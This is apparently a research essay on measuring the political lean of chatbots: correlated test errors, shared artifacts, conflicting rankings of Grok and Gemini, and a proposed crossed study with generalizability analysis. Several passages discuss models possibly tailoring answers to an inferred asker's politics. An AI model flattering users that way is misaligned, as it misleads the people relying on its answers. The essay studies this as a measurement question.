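The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has a variance of *v*, the average of *k* independent errors has a variance of *v/k*. Correlated errors cancel less, which raises the variance to *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The formula gives the number of independent tests whose average error would have that same variance.

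Rozado's 2024 study used 11 tests. If their errors correlated at 0.8, they would count as about 1.2 independent tests, which is 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.8). Even a thousand such tests would count as less than 1.25, because the result can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

The 0.8 is an illustration, since nobody has measured how strongly the errors of political tests correlate. In the measurement model, a test's error is s + b(k), apart from noise, and *r* is the share of that error's variance that comes from s. The correlations between questionnaires across models, such as the 0.71 between two economic scales, can't be used to estimate *r* because they mainly reflect d(m), the differences between models.

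We can also use the formula to estimate where another test would help most. In the next table, errors correlate at 0.8 within a family of tests and at 0.3 between families.

| Tests | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|
| 12 from one family | 1.2 |
| 3, one from each of three families | 1.9 |
| 12, four from each of three families | 2.1 |
| 4, one from each of four families | 2.1 |

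Nine more tests from the same three families add about as much evidence as one test from a new family. A researcher who already has several online quizzes therefore gains little from adding another.

If 26 models lean left, that is also much less than 26 separate pieces of evidence, because the models are not independent. Bruinsma and colleagues compared six models' positions on 107 Swedish proposals and found an average correlation of about 0.77 between pairs of models. Part of this correlation comes from the wording of the proposals, which affected all six. But companies also train their models on much the same text, and The Decoder suggests that xAI may have trained Grok on other chatbots' output.

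### When one artifact can produce all the agreement

A more precise average is of little use if every test shares the same error. To measure how strongly agreement between tests supports a real lean, we need a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that agreement if the lean is real divided by its probability if it isn't.

Suppose three methods each give the result "left" with probability 0.9 if the lean is real and 0.3 if it isn't. One "left" result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If the methods' errors are independent, three such results have a combined likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 96% sure that the lean is real.

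Now suppose the errors have a common source. If there is no real lean, a shared artifact is present with probability 0.25 and makes all three methods report "left". If the artifact is absent, each method wrongly reports "left" with probability 1/15. The error rate of a single method hasn't changed:

0.25 + 0.75 × 1/15 = 0.3

But the three reports together are now much weaker evidence:

- If the lean is real, all three report "left" with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.
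- If it isn't, they do so with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × (1/15)³, or about 0.2502.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.729 / 0.2502, or about 2.9.

Three methods are now no better than one, and the person who began with even odds should be only 74% sure. Checking each method's error rate separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rate is 0.3 in both cases.

The table shows what would happen if researchers improved on this situation in different ways. Each method still has an error rate of 0.3.

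| Evidence, all pointing left | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Three methods open to the artifact | 2.9 |
| A fourth method, also open to it | 2.6 |
| A fourth method that the artifact can't affect | 8.7 |
| The original three, with the probability of the artifact cut to 0.05 | 10.8 |

A fourth method with the same weakness slightly lowers the ratio, because an imperfect method will sometimes miss a real lean, while the artifact makes every method agree. Perfect agreement among many methods therefore begins to suggest the artifact.

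The last row shows why experiments on question format and on the inferred asker matter so much, even when they don't measure the lean again. They make a particular artifact less likely, which makes the existing agreement between methods more convincing.

### One instrument or several?

Many philosophers of science have held that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found exceptions, where repeated results from one instrument support a hypothesis more than results from several. Their model treats an unreliable instrument as one that gives random answers. An instrument that gives "left" ten times in a row is unlikely to be random, so the repetition is a reason to trust it.

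Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objects that unreliable sources may instead be biased in one direction. An instrument biased to the left would also report "left" ten times in a row, so the repetition wouldn't be a reason to trust it. The assumption of bias fits political tests better, because a model usually gets a similar score when it retakes a test, whether or not the test puts the centre in the right place.

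How much a second agreeing source adds depends heavily on whether it shares the first one's bias. Suppose a source is reliable with probability 0.5, and an unreliable source is equally likely to be biased to the left or to the right. One report of "left" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A second report of "left" leaves the ratio at 3 if its source has exactly the same bias, but raises it to 9 if its source is unrelated.

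Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* proves that in a model like this, two sources with unrelated reliability always support a hypothesis more than two that are reliable or unreliable together. But it also shows that testing a wider range of things doesn't always help. In one example, a source has a 75% chance of being reliable and checks for signs that appear in 33% of cases if the hypothesis is true and in 1% if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. If the same source then reports a second, different sign, the probability falls to 67%, because two uncommon signs seldom appear together and a source biased towards positive reports becomes the more likely explanation.

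Testing a chatbot's politics on many different tasks doesn't make up for using only one grader. If a single grading model finds a left slant in the chatbot's tax advice, restaurant reviews and bedtime stories, the grader may be at fault.

### Choosing a method for the rival it can rule out

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach argues that a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results left open. He rejects defining variety as statistical independence. On his account, two methods can have a lot in common and still be usefully different if the rival explanation predicts different results from them.

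In the debate about language models, it matters more which alternative explanations each method rules out than whether the methods are independent in general. Faulborn and colleagues' reversed statements closely resemble ordinary questionnaire items, but they rule out acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Using human readers rules out biased model graders as the source of a slant, even if both judge similar texts. Neither method rules out a slant caused by the model's assumptions about the asker.

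The weakness of Schupbach's approach is that researchers can rule out only the explanations they have thought of. Methods that differ in many respects still offer some protection against unknown artifacts, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody can list the ways an unknown artifact might work.

### What averages and correlations can't show

Even many perfectly consistent scores can't distinguish a real political lean from an artifact that the methods share. The scores below are invented for three models and contain no noise. Positive numbers mean a left lean.

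| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Method 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The average is 8, and the two methods correlate perfectly. The average gives only the sum of L (the models' average lean) and s (the shared artifact). These scores could arise if L is 8 and s is 0, if L is 0 and s is 8, or if each is 4.

The correlation doesn't reveal even the sum. If we subtract 8 from every score, the models average zero, but the methods still correlate perfectly.

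A measurement artifact that affects every model equally can't explain why one model scores further left than another. If very different methods put the models in the same order, that order probably reflects some property of the models, though the methods could still put the political centre in the wrong place.

### What if the methods disagree?

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objects that defenders of triangulation pick examples from the history of science in which the methods agreed. Methods often give conflicting answers, and it can be hard to tell whether they are independent. Heesen and colleagues reply to the first point that their results also cover disagreement, since a researcher can still take the most common answer.

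Trpin considers this a gamble in *Against methodological gambling*. Trpin shows that when methods conflict and a researcher doesn't know which to trust, withholding judgement has a higher expected utility than either taking the most common answer or relying on a single method.

Most methods agree on the direction of the lean, so Trpin's advice matters mainly for claims about which model leans furthest. The table shows where two companies' models place in six rankings.

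| Ranking | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado's combined index, January 2025 | Grok Beta: second least left-leaning of 20 models | 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash: the two most left-leaning |
| Human readers, spring 2025 | xAI: second most left-slanted of eight companies | Google: least slanted |
| Human readers, late summer 2025 | Furthest left of the major models | The only major model without a noticeable left slant |
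| Political Compass, late 2025 (Sakhawat and colleagues) | Grok 4: almost at the economic centre | 2.5 Pro: furthest from the centre of 26 models, on the libertarian left |
| Washington Post test, mid-2026 | Grok 4.3: only left-leaning arguments in 40% of answers, fifth of six models | 3.1 Pro: 7%, the lowest |
| Swedish writing tasks, summer 2026 (Bruinsma and colleagues) | Grok 4.3: furthest right of six models | 2.5 Pro: similar to Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral |

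#### Did Grok move from left to right?

The readers' 2025 judgments and the 2026 Swedish result concern models about a year apart, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. Grok 4.3 generated the Swedish texts between July 30 and August 12, 2026, while the readers judged models released by late summer 2025.

Grok's answers to political questions have changed between versions. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), the New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The same update could therefore have moved Grok right in a ranking based on economic questions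 and left in one based on social questions. Brookings also found Grok further right than before on the Political Compass, while Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal".

The two results also use different reference points, so a model can be to the right of its competitors and still left of what an American reader considers the centre.

The Washington Post and the Swedish team both tested Grok 4.3, so their results can be compared more directly. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. That is compatible with the Swedish result, where Grok was furthest right of the six models and almost equally close to the main centre-left and centre-right parties.

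The two studies also agree about Grok on transgender issues. In the Post's test, Grok's position on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning. In Sweden, its texts on introducing a third legal gender averaged −0.46, which is against the proposal, while the other five models' texts supported it. The studies used different languages, prompts and scoring, so this is good evidence that Grok 4.3 differs from its competitors on the subject. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, told Chalmers University of Technology that Grok's texts reflect more of Elon Musk's values and that Musk has said he wants this.

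The evidence therefore doesn't show that the 2025 human ratings conflict with the Swedish study. It also doesn't show that Grok moved steadily to the right over that year, because no single method measured both versions.

#### A clearer conflict over Gemini

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to reconcile because the models tested had the same name and version number. Human readers saw almost no slant in its answers, but it scored furthest from the centre on the Political Compass.

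The results for Gemini probably differ because the readers saw written answers, in which it could present both sides, while the questionnaire made it choose one. Brookings found that Gemini was the only chatbot that consistently refused to answer its questionnaires, even after repeated requests. A model that avoids taking sides when it can may still choose left-wing answers when it has to pick one.

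In that case, neither score is necessarily wrong. The questionnaire measures which side a model picks under pressure, and the readers measure how balanced its prose is. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a proposal to update Campbell and Fiske's framework, lists ambiguous distinctions between traits and methods among the obstacles to using later versions of the framework. Gemini is an example, since we could describe the gap between its scores as either a method error or a difference between two traits.

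#### Rankings by company

Company rankings are even less stable. In spring 2025, the Polarization Research Lab reported that readers perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, but by late summer Grok ranked first under much the same method. The LessWrong essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* reports that GPT-5.6 is furthest left on the Political Compass while GPT-4o is one of the most moderate models, but Rozado's index had placed GPT-4o fourth from the left among 20 models.

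A company's comparison of its own models can't show how they rank against competitors' models. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports an improvement over OpenAI's previous models. GPT-5 could be the least biased of OpenAI's models and still lean further left than another company's model.

Some rankings measure a different property. The evaluation company Vetto tested whether several models stayed neutral in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with another model acting as the user. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. In the Post's test, Gemini was the most balanced of these four, and the other three came in the same order as in Vetto's. Gemini may present both sides in a short answer but lose its neutrality during a long conversation. Vetto's results don't show which way a model moved when it failed, so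 they aren't evidence for or against a left lean.

### Which methods have least in common?

Two methods can share an error in how they elicit answers, how they score them or where they place the political centre. The table compares ten pairs of methods.

| Pair of methods | Elicitation | Scoring | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass and 8Values | Shared: forced choice, with some matching statements | Shared: answer keys | Similar: designers' zero points |
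| Political Compass and Pew panel questions | Shared: forced choice | Different: answer key; distance from respondents | Different: designer's zero; American voters |
| Smartvote and Swiss referendums | Similar: forced choice, with four options or two | Similar: agreement with parties | Shared: Swiss parties |
| Rozado's word pairs and policy labels | Largely shared: the same recommendations | Different: word count; GPT-4o mini | Different: Congress; the grader's idea of the centre |
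| Rozado's policy labels and sentiment ratings | Similar: free writing from different prompts | Shared: GPT-4o mini | Different: the grader's idea of the centre; equal warmth to both sides |
| IssueBench and the Swedish writing study | Shared: templates from one collection | Similar: model graders | Different: American voters; Swedish parties |
| Human readers and the Washington Post test | Shared: the same questions and similar instructions | Different: perceived slant; arguments present | Different: readers' idea of neutral; both sides present |
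| Human readers and IssueBench | Similar: free writing, but answers instead of essays | Different: people; a model grader | Different: readers' idea of neutral; American voters |
| Human readers and the Political Compass | Different: free writing; forced choice | Different: people; answer key | Different: readers' idea of neutral; designer's zero |
| Human readers and parliamentary motions | Different: free writing; votes | Different: people; agreement with parties | Different: readers' idea of neutral; party positions |

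The pairs closest to independent are human readers with parliamentary motions, and human readers with the Political Compass. The first pair has the least in common, since the motions also came from other countries and real parties had voted on them. But Chen and Elderson Nosti tested mostly small or old models on the motions, so the two studies are better evidence about language models in general than about any current model. The second pair can be compared on more recent models. Both methods show most models leaning left, but their results for Gemini differ sharply.

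Even these pairs share a feature, since none of the methods in the table, in their standard form, tells the model anything about the asker's politics. Agreement from human readers roughly triples the likelihood ratio if forced choice produces the lean, because the readers then correspond to the version of the worked example's fourth method that the artifact can't affect. If the lean comes from what models assume about an unidentified asker, the readers correspond to the version that the artifact can affect, and their agreement adds nothing.

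## What study would separate a real lean from a shared artifact?

Studies of political lean are hard to compare because they usually differ in several ways at once, as Barmettler's referendum experiment and Chen and Elderson Nosti's study of parliamentary motions do. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, faced the same problem with research on AI systems' preferences about what happens to them. Hung used a crossed design, in which every model answers every question in every format. Hung measured eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, using five kinds of prompt, with five repeats of each.

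A political version could have these factors:

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Current assistants from different companies | 8 |
| Task | Forced choice, free writing, a vote, labelling | 4 |
| Asker | Unstated, left-wing, right-wing, moderate, a realistic mix | 5 |
| Item | 100 pairs of opposite proposals | 200 |
| Repeat | A fresh run of the same prompt | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 96,000 responses, slightly more than Faulborn and colleagues collected.

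### A proposal from each side

Each pair of items contains one change that the left wants and one that the right wants, such as raising the top rate of income tax by five points and cutting it by five points. If support for a proposal runs from −1 to 1, the lean on a pair is half the difference:

**lean = (support for the left's proposal − support for the right's proposal) / 2**

A model that gives 0.6 to the tax rise and −0.4 to the tax cut has a lean of 0.5. The lean is zero if the model's answer is yes to everything or no to everything.

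Reversed statements, which Faulborn and colleagues used, remove the effect of agreeing too often but not the effect of a bias toward the status quo. A model with that bias would reject "raise the tax" and accept "don't raise the tax", so it would look right-wing. If the two statements were opposite proposals, such as "raise the tax" and "cut the tax", it would reject both. Barmettler's referendums only approximate such pairs, because the 23 in which "yes" was the progressive answer covered different subjects from the 17 in which it was the conservative answer.

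All four tasks use the same 200 proposals:

- In the forced choice, the model picks one of four answers, from strong support to strong opposition.
- In free writing, it responds to a request for an article or an explanation about the proposal.
- In the vote, it reads a bill with arguments from both sides and answers yes or no. The bills should be new, because models may remember how real votes ended.
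- In labelling, it decides whether comments in favour of the proposal break a rule against misleading claims. Fewer violations count as more support, so the comments for the two sides must be equally accurate.

The writing requests need particular care because Chalkidis found that the phrases inserted into templates can create a lean. Using only real prompts would leave too few for most combinations of topic, type of request and user stance. When Chalkidis sorted real prompts into 54 such combinations, only seven had more than 50 prompts. The best option is probably to have several models write requests based on real examples, and to have people from both parties check that the neutral ones are neutral.

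Three of the askers repeat Törnberg and Schimmel's manipulation. The fourth says they are a moderate who has voted for both parties, which states their politics more explicitly than the retiree or the student did in the team's follow-up. The fifth is a different person each time, drawn to match a representative panel of users, most of whom may reveal nothing about their politics. This condition measures the lean that users encounter in practice.

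Chatterjee sampled prompt features at random and notes that this covers each feature well but can't identify every complicated interaction. The study should therefore test every combination of the factors on which the competing explanations disagree and randomise the rest, such as the order and labels of the options.

Three repeats allow researchers to separate chance from real interactions between model, question and grader. Anand (2026) explains in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how precisely AI graders can score chatbots, that researchers with only one run can't tell whether an odd score comes from such an interaction or from noise. Each repeat also has to produce a new response. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated requests initially returned a stored copy of the earlier response, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

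### Who scores the writing

Only the free-writing task needs graders, but it produces 24,000 texts. Before grading, researchers should remove the names of the models and askers, along with phrases like "as a fellow conservative". Models from at least three companies would then grade every text, and human readers would grade a sample. If three Democrats and three Republicans read each of 2,000 texts, that makes 12,000 ratings, or about 670 readers at 18 ratings each. A consistent gap between the human and model scores would reveal an error that the model graders share.

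Adding texts doesn't make up for having one grader. Anand shows that a single grader's preference for some models over others doesn't average out as items are added, so reliability can't rise above a fixed limit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the limit on MT-Bench, a common set of test questions for chatbots, was 0.60 when the pool of possible graders included weak and outdated ones and just under 0.80 when it didn't. Graders from different model families also disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, so three graders from one company would seem more reliable than they are.

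Adding graders also helps more than collecting repeated answers. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that, for each of five models, differences between graders contributed more variance than differences between repeated answers.

The researchers should publish the spread of the scores as well as the average. As Chalkidis points out, an average of zero can mean that every text was balanced or that left-wing and right-wing texts cancelled out.

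### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, suits this kind of design. Classical test theory has a single error term, according to *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), whereas generalizability theory estimates how much of the variance comes from each source, such as the raters or the questions. Here, the researchers want to know about the models, and the tasks, askers and topics are sources of error. A simplified formula for the reliability of the differences between models is

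**G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × asker)/a + V(model × topic)/p + V(rest)/(t × a × p × r)]**

V(model) is the variance between the models' true averages. V(model × task) is large if the models' order changes from task to task, and the other terms work the same way. The letters t, a, p and r are the numbers of tasks, askers, pairs and repeats. G is the share of the observed differences between models that would remain, on average, in a new study with different tasks, askers and topics.

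Suppose the five variances, in order, are 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, with three repeats:

| Design | Tasks | Askers | Pairs | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical single-method study | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.43 |
| The same with ten times as many pairs | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.44 |
| The crossed design | 4 | 3 | 100 | 0.72 |

The crossed design counts only three askers because also counting the left-wing and right-wing askers would inflate the variance, as extreme personas did in Bućan and colleagues' study.

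Hung's results show how unreliable single-method studies can be. In that study, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the kind of prompt. G was 0.35 with five kinds of prompt, and Hung estimated that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 kinds. Doubling the kinds of prompt would have raised G to 0.52, while doubling the number of repeats would have raised it only to 0.38. Nobody has made the same calculation for political views, which may be more consistent than preferences about shutdown.

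Eight models are too few for a precise estimate of V(model). Even with perfect measurements, the true variance could plausibly be from 0.44 to 4.1 times the estimate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which applied the same theory to safety tests of five models, found a G of 0.25 with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The design could therefore measure the eight models' average lean well, but not how reliably it ranks them.

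Like a correlation, G doesn't measure the direction of the lean, so the answer to the main question depends on the average scores and what they are compared with.

### People as a check on the zero

Legislators with known voting records and voters with known party loyalties should go through the same procedure. Legislators could answer the forced-choice questions, as 184 Swiss legislators did for the Smartvote questionnaire, and vote on the bills. Voters could do the writing and labelling. Their results would set the scale for each task, with the average person on the left at 1, the average person on the right at −1 and the midpoint at 0.

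This human scale makes the four tasks comparable without removing the lean. Hung had no such scale and standardised the scores separately for each combination of model and prompt, which set every model's average to zero. That was harmless in a study of how models rank outcomes, but in a political study it would remove the lean being measured.

The human scores also show whether a quiz's zero point matches the views of moderate voters. If those voters score 0.3 to the left of zero, a model with the same score is no further left than they are.

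But a method that works well on people can still fail on models, so it needs to be checked on models too. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 20,993 people with 56 language models on a 300-item personality questionnaire. The people differed mainly in the traits the questionnaire was meant to measure. The models differed mainly in response bias, such as a tendency to agree, and five of them gave the same answer to every item.

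### Changing the lean on purpose

The strongest test of a method is to change a model's lean by further training and see whether the score changes too. If training shifts the lean by 2 points without changing the measurement errors, the score should also shift by 2 points. The score wouldn't change if the method measured only an artifact.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. The right-leaning and left-leaning copies also shifted in the expected directions on unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. The effect appeared both in free answers scored by a model and in forced choices that needed no grader. Answers to questions without political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Rozado's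 left-trained and right-trained models also differed on all four of his methods.

These experiments measure how much a model's score changes from before training to after it, so any constant error cancels out and the results can't show which score is politically neutral. For example, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers meant to be balanced, and the model moved to the right. Either the original model leaned left or the training answers leaned right, and the experiment can't settle which.

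Training can also change a model's score for reasons unrelated to politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained four small models on political and neutral texts. The neutral texts significantly changed the models' Political Compass scores in 26 of 32 comparisons, and the political texts did so in 24 of 32. A sound study therefore needs a control condition with the same amount of training on neutral text, and should count only the difference between the effects of political and neutral training.

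### What consistency training adds

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to be more even-handed, using about 1,000 prompts. Half asked the model to say how good or bad a position or figure on the left or right was, and the training rewarded helpful answers for both sides. The other half asked it to "Tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant, and Qwen3-14B earned the highest reward when its answer fell midway between the two.

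The researchers then tested the model on tasks outside the training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's paired requests | 82% | 98% |
| Position from forced choices between policies (negative = left) | −8.1 | −5.0 |

On the second measure, Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney 9.5. The even-handedness result is less surprising, because the paired requests resemble the training prompts. The forced-choice result is more informative, because the model's choices moved towards the centre when its writing became more balanced, even though the training never asked it to choose between policies. The original left-wing score is therefore unlikely to have come entirely from the forced-choice format.

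But the result could have other explanations. The study tested one model and had no sham condition. Training might also have weakened the model's preferences in general, which would move it closer to the centre without changing which side it favoured. Training one copy of the model toward the left and another toward the right would test this, because weaker preferences alone can't make a left-leaning model lean right.

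The study can't establish the correct zero point either. If Gemini's left-wing answer to a question is 2 points from the centre and its right-wing answer is 6, the midpoint between them is 2 points right of centre. Phan and colleagues checked that the two answers clearly differed, which they did for 97.6% of topics, but not that they were equally far from the centre. Another language model simulated the politicians' positions. The evaluation also treats some subjects as counterparts, such as the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, so a model that criticised Fuentes more harshly could count as biased.

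Phan and colleagues suggest using the same technique to reduce sycophancy, with a sycophantic answer at one end of the scale and a contrarian answer at the other. This could directly test whether models lean left to please an imagined asker. Researchers would train a model until its answers no longer depended on who was asking, then check whether the default lean remained.

Each trained copy needs only part of the study. With three open-weight models, four versions of each (left, right, sham and indifferent to the asker), four tasks, three askers and one run of the 200 items, the extra experiment needs 28,800 responses.

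Researchers can also change an open-weight model without retraining it. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening the pattern in either direction made the model's sentences more partisan. Removing it left some sentences leaning left and at least one leaning right, so removal isn't a dependable way to make a model neutral.

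### What each explanation predicts

The table compares four explanations for a left-leaning average score. "Moderates" are the human participants, and their score uses the method's own zero.

| Observation | Stable lean | Format artifact | Accommodation to the inferred asker | Misplaced reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, asker unstated | All left | Left only in tasks with the faulty format | All left | All left |
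| Asker says they are moderate | Still left | Still left in the same tasks | Close to zero | Still left |
| Moderates' own score | Close to zero | Usually close to zero | Close to zero | Left of zero |
| Model trained to the right | All tasks move right | Faulty tasks may not move | All tasks move right | All tasks move right |
| Model trained to ignore the asker | Still left | Still left in the same tasks | Close to zero | Still left |
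| Largest source of variance, apart from topics | Perhaps differences between models | Task, or model × task | Asker, or model × asker | Perhaps differences between models |

The reaction to a conservative asker isn't in the table, because a model with a lean of its own may also adapt to conservatives.

A stable lean and a misplaced reference point differ only in how politically moderate people score, so data from models alone could not distinguish them.

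### A decision rule

The researchers should publish their rule before collecting any data. The scores use the human scale, on which the average person on the left is at 1. The threshold of 0.2 is arbitrary, but setting it in advance would prevent the team from choosing a convenient one later.

1. A task shows a left lean if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 0.2. It shows no important lean if the whole interval is between −0.2 and 0.2. Otherwise, the result is undecided.
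2. The lean is stable if all four tasks show it with both the unstated and the moderate asker, and all four also respond to left and right training after subtraction of the sham effect.
3. The lean depends on format if some tasks show it and others show no important lean. It is probably an artifact if the tasks that show it don't respond to training.
4. Accommodation is the main cause if the lean falls by more than half with a moderate asker and again falls by more than half in the model trained to ignore the asker.
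5. The reference point is the main cause if a method shows a lean from its own zero but no important lean from the human midpoint.

The causes can also combine, so estimating how much each contributes would be more useful than simply calling the lean real or an artifact. For example, if the lean is 0.60 when the asker's politics are unstated and 0.45 when the asker is moderate, accommodation accounts for about a quarter of it.

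If the lean varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error from 100 pairs is 0.05, so the confidence interval is about ±0.1 around the estimate. An estimate above 0.3 would count as a left lean, and one between −0.1 and 0.1 as no important lean. More repeats would hardly narrow the interval, because its width depends mainly on the number of topics.

Simulated data can show whether the rule works. Hung simulated 200 studies in which the kind of prompt had no effect, and the analysis still attributed an average of 28% of the model-specific variance to it. The real data gave 87.6%, compared with a maximum of 44% in the simulations. A team studying political skew could simulate each of the four explanations and count how often the rule identifies the right one.

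The rule must also cover missing answers. All eight of Hung's models passed a preliminary test for refusals, but three later gave too many unusable answers, so the main analysis used only the other five. A political study should test for refusals separately on each task and have replacement models ready.

### What remains to be done

Researchers have already completed many parts of the design, though not on the same models and proposals.

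| Part | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the asker | Törnberg and Schimmel, on three questionnaires | Votes, labelling and an explicit moderate |
| Changing the task | Barmettler, with a questionnaire and referendums | The same proposals in both tasks |
| Testing wording in two formats | *Framing the Narrative*, with multiple choice and open text | Votes and labelling |
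| Graders from several companies | Chalkidis; Phan and colleagues | Readers from both parties scoring the same texts |
| Changing the lean by training | Graham and colleagues; Phan and colleagues | A sham condition and all four tasks |
| Dividing up the variance | Hung, on non-political preferences | Political questions |

Even the complete study couldn't rule out the broadest form of accommodation, in which models tailor answers to a presumed preference for left-leaning ones, including when askers describe themselves as moderates. If this tailoring persisted after a model was trained to ignore the asker, it would look exactly like a stable lean.

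No study can establish which reference point is right, either. As in the minimum-wage example, the same answer can be left of one reference point and right of another, and a larger sample would only measure each distance more precisely. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates before recommending a policy. Choosing between a midpoint, a majority and an assembly requires deciding whom an assistant's politics should represent.
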